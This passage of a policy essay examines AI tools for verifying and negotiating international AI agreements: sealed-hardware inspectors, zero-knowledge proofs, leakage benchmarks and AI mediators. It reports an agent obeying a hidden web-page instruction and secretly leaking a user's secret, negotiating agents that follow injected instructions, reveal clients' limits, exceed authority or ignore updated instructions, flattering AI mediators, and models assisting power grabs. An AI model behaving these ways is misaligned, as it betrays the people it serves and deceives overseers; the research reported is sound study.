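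He thinks this can start a feedback loop. A government that fears what its data will reveal provides less of it, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. The treaty's opponents use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and makes the government more fearful. Better analysis can speed up the loop because it helps with both detecting violations and spying.

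Daley does not measure either effect, and the loop is not inevitable. Whether a tool helps depends on how much it increases detection compared with exposure, as the example of Arvia and Belmar shows.

| Monitoring method | Access needed to deter cheating | Most access Belmar can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inspection | 67% | 50% | No |
| AI that doubles detection and raises exposure by 40% | 33% | 36% | Yes |
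| AI that doubles detection and triples exposure | 33% | 17% | No |
| Confidential inspector that halves exposure | 67% | 100% | Yes |

The two AI systems in the middle rows catch violations equally well, but only one makes a deal possible. A developer who reported only the detection rate would miss this difference.

Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but adds that this work does not show whether a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state. No such design could limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

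### How a confidential inspector would work

Coe and Vaynman considered a human version of this remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the inspected state complied. Both sides would have to trust it. The other state might suspect it of covering up violations, and the inspected state might fear that spies had joined its staff, as they reportedly did in Iraq. Forethought and others hope that a machine could be easier to trust, because both governments could examine it beforehand.

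1. The governments agree on a question, such as whether any undeclared training run used more than 10²⁶ operations, and on the possible answers.
2. The inspected state loads its records into sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, which hides the data even from the people who operate the computer.
3. The hardware produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Each government compares this with the fingerprint of the program it approved, a check called remote attestation.
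4. An AI system inside the hardware examines the records and looks for gaps or contradictions.
5. The hardware releases one of the agreed answers: "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence".
6. The program deletes the records and everything the AI system wrote about them.

Much of this technology already exists for companies that want to use AI on private data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that remote attestation confirms which software is running, but that software could still send data out over the network, so someone has to review the code. The paper's design also doesn't cover side channels, such as information an outsider could get by timing the computer's work. Users also have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, because its certificates are used to verify the attestation's signature. The manufacturers the paper mentions,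 Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, which would be a problem for China.

Shiina and colleagues built a system that records every disclosure an AI agent makes, including its content, recipient and reason, before any data leaves. In one of their demonstrations, a user told an agent a secret and asked it not to share it. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The system's record would let the user discover the leak. Recording added only 0.44% to task time.

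A record like this works for a business that would lose customers if caught misusing their data. It is less useful to a government, because learning that a military secret has leaked does not make it secret again. An AI inspector for a treaty should therefore have no internet connection. Even then, the state under inspection supplies the records it inspects and could hide instructions in them, such as an instruction to report that everything is in order.

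### How valuable a secret can sealed hardware protect?

Inventors face a similar problem. An investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but may steal it afterward. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a solution in which each side sends an AI agent into sealed hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea there, and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it deletes everything.

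Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. An inventor who fears theft makes no deal and gets 40. If agents make the deal inside the hardware, they split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30. Unlike in this deal, the secret in a treaty inspection would stay hidden even if the inspection succeeded, but the inspection would depend on the same promise of deletion.

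The arrangement fails if breaking into the hardware is worth more than it costs. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If each conspirator has a probability *p* of detection and detection brings a penalty *C*, the hardware can protect a secret worth up to

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

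With a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, one provider could be trusted with a secret worth up to $10 million. If three providers had to conspire, the limit would be $210 million, and with ten it would be about $102 billion.

The limit grows so quickly because the formula treats each provider's chance of detection as independent. A government could order every provider in its territory to cooperate in a theft and could protect them all from punishment, so ten American companies might protect China no better than one. Some providers would have to be outside the control of both governments, or each government would have to control enough of them to block a theft by the other. Fines would also do little to deter a state that believed the secret could give it a decisive military lead.

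### Can a language model keep a secret?

Even perfectly secure hardware would not protect a secret if the AI system running on it revealed the secret in its answer. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) tested whether seven language models would leak a secret in their writing. Each model was given a secret word, told not to mention or hint at it, and asked to write a short story. A language model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to choose the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time.

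The secret word never appeared in a story, but for four of the models the reader chose correctly between about 70% and 79% of the time. Grok 4 scored 64%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and GPT-5.4 42%. A score below 50% can also indicate a leak, because the model may have avoided the secret word so carefully that its story resembles the wrong one. When the word was "violin", one story featured a slender stringed instrument with a warm amber glow. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the reader named the exact word within 20 guesses for 14 of 30 stories.

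Stronger instructions made this avoidance more obvious. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid any theme connected with the word, most scores fell far below 50%. A model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove too fast. A reader that knew about the instruction could often score well by reversing its first choice, but it could rarely name the word.

Opus matched stories written by DeepSeek V3.2 to their secrets 87% of the time, while DeepSeek matched its own stories 78% of the time. A better reader can therefore extract more from the same text, which supports Daley's concern about future systems analysing stored data. Larger models also leaked more in the two model families that Holtzman and West compared by size, so progress in AI won't necessarily solve the problem by itself.

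An inspector's report, however, can leave less room for leaks than a short story does. Most of the models leaked little or nothing about their secrets in five-paragraph essays, and none leaked any in short jokes, partly because they told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. A confidential inspector should be just as predictable. If it can give only three answers, it cannot leak secrets through imagery or emphasis.

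Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. Twenty such questions are enough to find one number among a million, so a government that could choose each question after seeing the last answer could work out exactly how many chips its rival had. The treaty would need to fix the questions in advance and limit how often anyone could ask them. Refusing to answer can also reveal information. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI systems that argue before a judge, finds that accurate transcripts can gradually disclose what they should hide, and that breaking off an exchange can too. An inspector should therefore keep no transcript for later use, although this would make its mistakes harder to investigate.

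*CredLeakBench* (2026) measures a related weakness, the tendency of AI systems acting on a user's behalf to give away passwords and other credentials. Telling the systems to check a website's domain before sending anything reduced leaks and increased the number of completed tasks for five of seven models. With GPT-5-mini, leaks fell by 49.5 percentage points. But with Gemini 3.6 Flash, a policy on the use of stored passwords reduced leaks by only 10.5 points and reduced task completion by 56.3 points. An AI inspector with a safeguard like that might protect every secret by answering "not enough evidence" most of the time.

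Testing can reveal that an inspector leaks secrets, but proving that it doesn't is much harder. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that causes a leak from certifying that every prompt in a defined set stays below an agreed risk. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts caused no leak, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts would. However, a spy would not choose prompts at random and might need only one that worked. A short list of permitted questions would also help, because testers could check them all.

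### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a sealed box. It is a mathematical procedure that convinces a checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A state could publish a fingerprint of its computing records and then prove that they contain no undeclared run of more than 10²⁶ operations. Its rival would not see the records or have to trust a chipmaker.

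The proof would cover only the records, so inspectors would still need chip counts and network devices to check that the records were complete and true. Proving a large AI calculation this way also takes far more computing than doing the calculation.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can check all claims that depend on an outside source, such as a laboratory experiment or an expert's judgement. This holds even if the checker has far more time than the original work took.

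In a simplified version of the argument, a company claims to have a molecule that passes every laboratory test, but wants to keep its structure secret. A table lists the test results for every possible molecule, one per row. A dishonest company could pick any row and behave as if that molecule had passed. The checker can expose the lie only by looking up the real results in that row. It can't tell beforehand whether the company is honest, so it has to look up the row either way, and then it knows the molecule. The result also applies to debates between AI systems, in which the dishonest side could tell the judge the secret if it knew it.

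This does not rule out zero-knowledge checks for any particular treaty, because the proof concerns the general case and assumes that the test results are random. Chiesa and colleagues also show how to get around it by having the outside source sign each of its answers. The state can then prove that it holds properly signed answers that support its claim, without revealing the questions or the results. But the source sees the questions, and both sides have to trust it to sign only genuine answers and to protect its signing key.

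For a compute threshold, the data could come from power meters or network devices that sign their readings. Engineers from both countries could take apart samples of these devices, which is easier than examining a language model's reasoning. The check is mostly arithmetic, so an ordinary program could do it, avoiding the risk that a language model might invent an account or follow hidden instructions.

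An AI inspector would be more useful for rules that require judgement. But a zero-knowledge proof could show only that an approved AI system had reached a certain verdict about the hidden records, not that the verdict was right. If the governments wanted a human expert to confirm the verdict, the expert would have to see the evidence and sign the answer, so both governments would again need to find someone they trusted with the secret.

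## Can AI analysis and negotiation tools produce better terms?

A confidential inspector can check only rules that governments have agreed to, so governments first have to negotiate rules worth checking. AI tools could help by giving both sides the same forecast of what a proposal would do, and by finding trades in which each side concedes on issues that matter more to the other. Diplomats used computer models for both tasks decades before language models existed. Those talks produced treaties, so they are a better guide to what analysis can achieve than most recent experiments with AI.

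### How trading beats splitting the difference

Suppose Arvia and Belmar are negotiating over how often inspectors may visit data centres and how high to set the ceiling on training compute. Arvia wants frequent inspections and a low ceiling, while Belmar wants rare inspections and a high ceiling. Each government divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much each matters to it. Arvia mostly fears cheating, so it gives inspections 80 points and the ceiling 20. Belmar mostly wants its AI companies to grow, so it gives inspections 20 and the ceiling 80.

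If they meet halfway on both issues, each government gets half of its 80 points and half of its 20, or 50 in total. If Arvia gets the inspections it wants and Belmar gets the ceiling it wants, each scores 80.

| Deal | Arvia's score | Belmar's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Arvia's inspections and Belmar's ceiling | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| A mediator's deal after Belmar misstates its priorities | 57 | 86 | 143 |

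This trade is easy to spot, but real treaties have many more clauses. Twenty clauses with three possible versions each allow about 3.5 billion packages, which a computer can search far faster than a team of diplomats.

The bottom row shows what happens if Belmar lies. Suppose a mediator looks for the best deal that gives both sides the same score, and Belmar reports 60 points for inspections and 40 for the ceiling. The simple trade then appears to give Arvia 80 points and Belmar only 40, so the mediator compensates Belmar by settling about 29% of the inspections issue in its favor. Belmar's true score rises from 80 to 86, while Arvia's falls from 80 to 57. Forethought concedes that its design for an AI mediator has this weakness.

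A high total score also doesn't guarantee a good treaty, because the points measure only how satisfied the two governments are. The highest-scoring trade may produce frequent inspections to enforce a limit that is too high to change anything.

Priorities also depend on what each government expects. Belmar may want a high ceiling because it thinks a low one would ruin its companies, and a forecast that both governments trusted might show that the damage would be small. If they still disagree, they can write a treaty whose terms depend on which of them is right. Suppose Arvia expects that within a year developers will need only half as much compute to build dangerous models, and Belmar doubts it. They could agree that the ceiling will fall only if joint tests show such a change. Arvia would expect the ceiling to fall and Belmar would expect it to stay high, so both would have a reason to sign.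 The government that turns out to be wrong may then want to leave.

### A mining model at the Law of the Sea talks

Between 1973 and 1982, delegates at a United Nations conference on the Law of the Sea had to decide what companies should pay to mine metal-rich nodules from the deep ocean floor, which nobody had yet done commercially. Developing countries wanted large revenues from a resource that the UN had declared the common heritage of mankind, and industrial countries wanted terms that would let their companies make a profit.

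In 1978 J. D. Nyhart and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a model of the costs and revenue of an imaginary mine, which delegates could use to see how a proposed fee would affect the mine's profits. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe its effect on the negotiations in their guide *Getting to Yes*. India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted no initial fee. The model indicated that a fee of that size, due about five years before a mine earned any money, would make mining almost impossible. But it also indicated that companies could afford some initial fee. Until then, the American delegates had relied mostly on information from the mining companies. Both governments reconsidered their positions after seeing the results.

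The 1982 convention set an application fee of $500,000 and a fixed annual fee of $1 million. A company could then pay either a charge on the metal it produced or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. That share rose with the company's return on investment, from 35% to as much as 70%. The sliding scale meant that delegates did not have to agree on how profitable mining would be. Governments that predicted huge profits could expect to collect most of them, and companies that predicted modest profits could expect to pay a lower rate.

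In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations in which analysts' models played a part. He argued that a model can suggest gains for both sides if it appears independent and credible. It can also let a delegation abandon a position without conceding to its opponent, since a minister can tell voters that the figures changed. But he thought models might be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

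That is roughly what happened with the United States. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, and his government voted against the convention the following year. It objected to limits on production, a duty to share mining technology and the powers of a new international authority. Better estimates of mining profits could not have resolved those objections. *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (Sebenius, 1984) covers both the sophisticated financial agreement and the American rejection of the convention.

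In 1994 governments revised the mining rules to win over the industrial countries. They replaced the detailed payment formulas with general principles, including that the payment system should be fair and that rates should be similar to those for mines on land, according to the International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017), a summary of a workshop on payments. Most industrial countries then joined the convention, but the United States still has not.

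Commercial mining under the convention has not begun, so no one can say whether companies would have complied with the payment terms. Governments were still negotiating the regulations in March 2026, according to *Using International Law to Protect Marine Biodiversity from Deep-Sea Mining* (Berman, Owley and Broad, 2026). The delegates of the 1970s had shared a forecast of what a mine would earn, but many also wrongly believed that mining would start soon. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily repeat this mistake, since they would rely on forecasts of a technology that changes much faster.

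The International Seabed Authority later hired another MIT laboratory to compare payment systems (MIT, *Development of an Economic Model*, 2022). In a presentation on the results, MIT (2022) said that any of the proposed systems could be designed to meet the desired objectives. Governments therefore have to settle the objectives before anyone can calculate the royalty rates. Analysts can use a model to find the rate that would raise a given sum, but governments have to make the political choice of how much companies should keep.

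### Different sulphur cuts for different countries

A computer model had a more visible effect on Europe's treaties on acid rain. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol that required each party to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Every party complied, but critics said the cuts were too small to do much for the environment. Downs and colleagues would expect this pattern. The uniform percentage also didn't account for where each country's sulphur landed or how much it cost to remove.

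To take account of both, researchers in Austria built a model called RAINS at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union had helped to found. The model starts with each country's emissions and the cost of reducing them, and estimates where the wind carries the sulphur. It then compares the amount that falls on each area with that area's "critical load", which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly amount unlikely to harm ecosystems in the long term. It can also search for the cheapest set of national cuts that would achieve a chosen goal.

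Suppose that removing a tonne of sulphur costs €200 in one country and €400 in another. Half of the first country's sulphur falls on vulnerable lakes, but only a tenth of the second country's does. Keeping a tonne out of the lakes therefore costs €400 in the first country and €4,000 in the second. If both countries had to make the same percentage cut, much of the money would be spent in the second country, where each euro protects the lakes less.

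Negotiators adopted cost-effectiveness as a guiding rationale for a new sulphur protocol in 1994, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. Each country received its own target. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000 and Spain by 35%, while Greece was allowed to increase its emissions. Some countries had to cut far more than the old 30% rule had required, so the model helped change what the parties promised.

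Governments still had to choose the goal. They could not keep sulphur below the critical load everywhere, so they aimed to close 60% of the gap. They also bargained over the results. Britain accepted an 80% cut by 2010, ten years after Sweden's deadline for the same percentage cut. The United States did not sign the protocol, and Russia signed but did not ratify it. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that Europeans and North Americans had different attitudes to using such models.

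Most parties met their targets, and Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak around 1980 to 1990. But power companies were also switching from coal to gas, the European Union was passing its own pollution laws, and much of eastern Europe's heavy industry had collapsed. IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without such a model. The claim is hard to check, because IIASA built the model and nobody can know how the talks would have gone without it. The model's effect on the 1994 text is easier to believe, because negotiators could hardly have tailored cuts to environmental damage without some estimate of where each country's sulphur fell.

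Both models had an advantage over a language model because delegates could examine the equations, question the assumptions and try their own numbers. If the United States and China used the same language model for advice, at least one of them would probably have to trust a company in the other country. They might do better to have AI help their experts build an ordinary simulation that each side can check for itself.

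### AI mediators in experiments

A 2024 paper in *Science* by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system designed to find common ground on political questions. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views moved closer together. But nobody had to give anything up to endorse a statement, so the experiment is stronger evidence about AI's usefulness in drafting than in bargaining.

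*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reported a test of AI mediation in disputes where the two sides could trade concessions. In each dispute, one of 164 Americans played an online seller, and the language model GPT-4o played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. They could bargain over a refund, apologies and the hostile reviews they had posted about each other. Each seller divided 100 points among these issues and could earn up to $3 extra by winning the ones they valued most. An AI mediator based on GPT-5 joined 55 of the disputes, an untrained human mediator joined 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

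The mediators could step in after every message. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities and the human mediators at 7%, according to another language model that classified the messages. The suggestions also differed in quality. In one dispute, the AI proposed that the buyer apologise and the seller remove a review and give a 20% store credit. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to make some compromises.

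The AI's advantage over human mediators grew as the two sides' priorities became more different, as the example of Arvia and Belmar would suggest. This effect was statistically significant for the sellers' scores, but narrowly missed the usual threshold for the two sides' combined score (*p* = 0.056). The AI did not clearly help people reach agreement. Talks failed in 47% of disputes with an AI mediator, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with none, and differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

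Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, and the sellers earned their bonus by achieving the priorities they had stated. A government, by contrast, could tell the mediator one set of priorities and pursue another. When Hale and Gratch asked the sellers to rank their priorities again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58). The human mediators were also novices, so the study does not show how an AI would compare with an experienced diplomat.

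In most negotiations, the mediator has to find out what each side wants. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (June 2026), Bergen and Kraus tested whether AI could do this before the talks began. They gave 38 students a dispute between roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. The students discussed it for eight to ten minutes, 20 with an AI system and 18 with a professional mediator. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

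But the AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the professionals. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by 0.20 on a five-point scale. Students who had seen a professional rated them 0.36 less important, which suggests that they had become more flexible. An AI adviser that flatters a minister might likewise make every demand seem essential and leave less to trade. In a second test with 22 students, new instructions reduced the AI's affirming messages to 16.8%. No negotiation followed either test, so the tests don't show whether the preparation led to better deals.

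### Does an agreement mean the agent did its job?

If each government has its own AI delegate, the delegate also has to represent it faithfully. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as agents bargaining over matters such as refunds, medical bills and deposits. Each agent was told the worst terms the party it represented would accept, which private facts to protect and when it needed permission. To succeed, it had to reach an acceptable agreement if one was possible and walk away if not, without exceeding its authority or revealing the private facts.

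The models' success rates across 1,435 scenarios ranged from 6% to 75%. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Models that reached more agreements also tended to represent their principals better, but 48% of all agreements involved at least one breach of duty, so a deal was weak evidence that the agent had behaved properly.

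AI agents often revealed the worst terms their client would accept. In one case, a model asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145. The provider gave her $145. An AI delegate that revealed the lowest compute ceiling its government could accept would probably get that ceiling. Agents also obeyed instructions hidden in the other side's messages in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained them, depending on the model.

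Some agents did not follow their principal's updated instructions. When a principal tightened its limit during the talks, 13% of the agreements reached afterwards met only the old limit. Governments often revise their instructions during negotiations, so this mistake could produce a deal that a foreign ministry had already ruled out.

Liu's results probably exaggerate the harm from some mistakes, because the simulated opponent exploited every disclosed limit, which today's AI negotiators often fail to do. Liu also did not test the leading commercial models, which may perform better. But within the two model families that Liu compared by size, larger models were not significantly more faithful. Giving one model a checklist of the agent's duties did not significantly raise its success rate either.

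A faithful agent can still negotiate a deal that doesn't work. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) had AI agents negotiate tariffs and trade shares for six simulated countries, then calculated what happened when the countries carried out the deals. A deal could fail, for example, because an exporter promised more cobalt than it could produce, or because a larger share for one supplier squeezed out another that the importer also needed. Agents told to reason step by step reached agreement 75% of the time, but their countries' economic score was only 57.1 out of 100. Countries whose agents also learned from the results of earlier deals averaged 68.8.

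The learning agents improved from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 simulated histories. Real governments can't negotiate a treaty 20 times to see which version works, but they could use a simulation to look for terms that can't be carried out. Kong and colleagues stress that their simulation does not predict real economies.

### What diplomats have tried

Climate talks can involve more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents. Negotiators from nine African countries used AI to prepare for such talks at a UN site in Bonn in July 2025. The system interviewed them, suggested questions and summarised their input so that they could set priorities and find common ground. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 91% of participants said they had gained insights they would otherwise have missed, and the time spent on coordination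 fell by 60%.

The founders of ComplexChaos, the company that supplied the system, wrote the article. Its figures come from feedback after the sessions, and it does not give the number of participants or describe a comparison group. The article does not identify any treaty clause that changed as a result of the exercise, though the participants may well have found the tool useful, and a small delegation might gain a lot from faster preparation. The countries in the exercise were also looking for a common position, which is easier than bargaining with a rival.

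Records of real disputes are a stricter test. For *TradeVerse*, Banerjee and Dasgupta (2026) collected the minutes of 1,170 trade concerns that governments had raised at the World Trade Organization since 1995. They asked six language models to read the history of each dispute and write the accused government's final statement. In one dispute, China repeatedly objected to Türkiye's extra tariffs on electric vehicles, and the models had to write Türkiye's next reply. The models' statements were fluent and diplomatic in tone, but shared little specific content with what the governments actually said.

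The models were better at guessing the hidden name of the responding government, with accuracy between 81% and 93%. All six were more accurate for Western countries than for others. The minutes are public, so the models may also have recognised some disputes from their training data. A tool that sounds like a diplomat but gets the government's aims wrong could be worse than an obviously clumsy one, because a busy ministry might not notice the mistakes.

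### Would the results hold for governments?

Public research on AI in foreign policy is very scarce. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, July 2026) screened 79,954 papers on AI and related subjects and found only 12 that directly evaluated AI systems on foreign policy or a close substitute for it. Seven used games such as Diplomacy and Civilization. The true number is probably higher, because the search covered mainly titles and abstracts and governments may have run secret tests. But outsiders cannot use secret tests to judge whether the tools work.

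Games are a doubtful substitute for treaty talks. In Diplomacy, seven players make and break alliances to gain control of a map of Europe. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that people who discussed specific moves and built rapport tended to gain more territory. However, players gain territory at each other's expense, and no promise is binding. An AI system could become very good at Diplomacy by learning whom to betray, but that skill would not help two governments find terms that both would keep.

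Pozniak and Sania explain why statecraft is hard to test. Governments hide some of their preferences, misrepresent others, and pursue several goals at once, including their leaders' political survival. A foreign minister may also need the approval of a parliament or other parts of the government, whereas the volunteers in the mediation experiments didn't have to persuade anyone else to ratify their deals.

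Such a veto can remove all the gains from trading. Suppose Belmar's parliament will reject any treaty that gives Arvia more than half of the inspections it wants. Arvia can then get at most 40 points from inspections. To beat the 50 points it gets from splitting both issues evenly, it needs more than 10 of its 20 points for the ceiling, which would leave Belmar with less than 50. Even a perfect mediator could not find a deal on these two issues that is better for both sides than an even split. They would need another issue, such as trade in chips, on which Belmar could offer something that Arvia values more than Belmar does.

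AI might help negotiators estimate sooner what a parliament would accept, for example by analysing speeches and past votes. It could not change the parliament's position. A government could also pretend to face a domestic veto to win concessions, and the other side's analysts would have to judge whether to believe it.

Pozniak and Sania recommend testing AI on limited foreign ministry tasks, such as listing policy options or flagging ambiguous clauses, with a person responsible for the final decision. Researchers could then compare diplomats working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Some test cases could come from past negotiations, provided their outcomes were not in the models' training data.

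The evidence so far best supports using AI for problems that both governments want to solve. For example, the United States and China still have to settle which AI incidents their new channel covers. An AI system could draft definitions, apply each to hundreds of hypothetical incidents and show where the two governments would disagree. Each side could check the results with its own experts, and neither would have to reveal the worst terms it would accept. A limit on training compute would be much harder to negotiate, because both governments have the strongest reasons to hide the facts that a mediator needs most.

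## Could the same tools make agreements worse?

If AI systems can work out what a rival will accept, the government with the better system has an advantage in negotiations. Conspirators could also use a private channel built for diplomats. And in 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond what their developers had authorised, which is a reason to be wary of using them as inspectors.

### Stronger models get better terms

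*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had AI agents bargain as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. When OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini played both sides, the buyer captured 41.9% of the gains. When the stronger GPT-5.2 replaced it as buyer, the buyer's share rose to 52.3%. Stronger models gained mainly by holding out longer. Pairing unequal models did not noticeably shrink the total gains, so the stronger side's extra gains came from the weaker side. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar pattern in consumer sales. Among six sizes of the Chinese model Qwen2.5, the larger versions got better prices both as buyers and sellers.

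A state with a weaker AI negotiator might still prefer the resulting treaty to none, but it would have less reason to comply. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose poor terms cut the agreement's yearly value to that state from 2 to 1.5. The detection rate needed to keep the state in compliance then rises from 28% to 37%.

Unequal monitoring can do more damage. If deterrence requires catching 28% of violations, and Arvia catches 60% of Belmar's while Belmar catches only 20% of Arvia's, the treaty deters Belmar but not Arvia. Belmar would probably foresee this and refuse to sign, so Arvia has a selfish reason to share its monitoring tools if it wants the agreement.

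The bargaining advantage is less dependable than these experiments suggest. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* also compared models from different companies and found that the more capable model did not always gain more. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that AI agents could mostly tell what the other side wanted but did not use that knowledge to plan concessions over several rounds. A template for proposing trades made their offers clearer but no more effective. Developers may well fix this by training models on whole negotiations.

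Small states are also at a disadvantage now. A ministry with four negotiators may gain more from an average AI adviser than a ministry with four hundred gains from an excellent one. But that depends on the price, and Forethought worries that negotiation and arbitration tools could use a lot of computing power and so mainly help wealthy users. It also expects diplomats to adopt the tools more slowly than businesses.

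### Would China trust an American inspector?

A single AI mediator or inspector serving both sides would avoid a contest between national systems, but someone would have to build it. The Straits Times reported that when Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that calls its rival's models dangerous is unlikely to let one of them inspect its own laboratories.

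Researchers have measured less national bias in models than this distrust would suggest. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. The researchers asked each model to help a user gain power or take it from someone else, then swapped the nationalities of the two parties. Average refusal rates for the American and Chinese sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. The models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help the United States take power from others, and the researchers found no sign that this depended on the developer's country.

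Other tests point in the opposite direction. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared four models' rankings of countries with a reference that the researchers treated as unbiased. The models almost always ranked the United States too high and tended to rank China too low. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires about morals and values. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference. An inspector that China built itself could therefore still make judgments that reflect American values.

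How much an inspector's values matter depends on the rule it is checking. Adding up training compute takes little value judgment, but deciding whether a military system is "defensive" requires it.

Whoever writes the instructions for an AI inspector can also bias it. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested how models judge historical disputes between countries. Four models told in French to answer as a Chinese patriot sided with China in 84% to 100% of its disputes with Britain. Adding an instruction to avoid bias lowered one model's rate from 84% to 74% and did not change the other three. Both governments would therefore have to approve the full instructions as well as the model. Even then, a low average bias would not rule out that the builder had trained the model to favour its own side in one rare but important case.

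### The same secrecy could help a coup

A confidential mediator that would let diplomats explore a concession without admitting to it could also help officers plan a coup or companies fix prices. An officer who wants to overthrow a government has to find allies without approaching someone loyal to it. Suppose 30 officers would each join a coup if at least 20 others did, but none dares to say so. The mediator could ask each of them privately and reveal their names only if enough agreed.

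Forethought acknowledges these dangers and adds that AI companies might collude against the rest of society. It also describes a slower harm, in which automated deals replace social ties that give people a reason to behave well. One of its proposed tools would predict how a constitution or treaty will work in practice, which could help a government close loopholes but could also help someone planning to seize power find them.

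Governments can also cooperate to repress people. Two of them might agree to hand over each other's exiled dissidents and use AI to check that both did so. Such an agreement could have demanding terms, perfect compliance and a large effect, but the world would be better off without it.

AI models themselves provide only limited protection. In tests by Martorell and colleagues, models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests that targeted one person and 41.3% of those that targeted a whole society, so they still helped with more than half of the most serious requests. The requests named no illegal methods, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results do not show how a model would respond to an explicit coup plan. But refusal rates for requests about power ranged from about 1% to 35% between models, and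 plotters could choose a model that rarely refuses.

Forethought still favours building selected tools. It argues that the benefits are very large, and that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist cartels and coups. It thinks someone will almost inevitably develop the tools, so careful people who start early can influence which versions appear and how widely they spread. It also thinks some uses carry little risk, such as group facilitation that everyone can observe. But it leaves open whether the tools would do more good than harm overall.

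If the tools are coming anyway, there is good reason to work on safeguards now, but less reason to speed up the tools' development. Forethought's safest examples are open or widely shared, whereas rivals negotiating over AI would most need confidential tools. A narrow device is easier to justify than a general mediator. For example, a conspirator would have little use for a sealed computer that can only compare a country's training compute with an agreed limit.

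### Does AI advice weaken restraint?

Governments are likely to use AI when deciding whether to go to war, as well as when negotiating. Raven Sentry, an AI system the US military tried out in Afghanistan between 2019 and 2021, reportedly predicted insurgent attacks with about 70% accuracy. Some scholars of international relations argue that relying on such systems, even if a person always makes the final decision, could make states less likely to respect norms of restraint, such as the rule that war must be a last resort.

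The argument starts with how states learn. A government that has broken a norm may face criticism, examine what went wrong and change how it makes decisions. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, a British inquiry concluded that peaceful options had not run out and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then reviewed how advice and information reached ministers.

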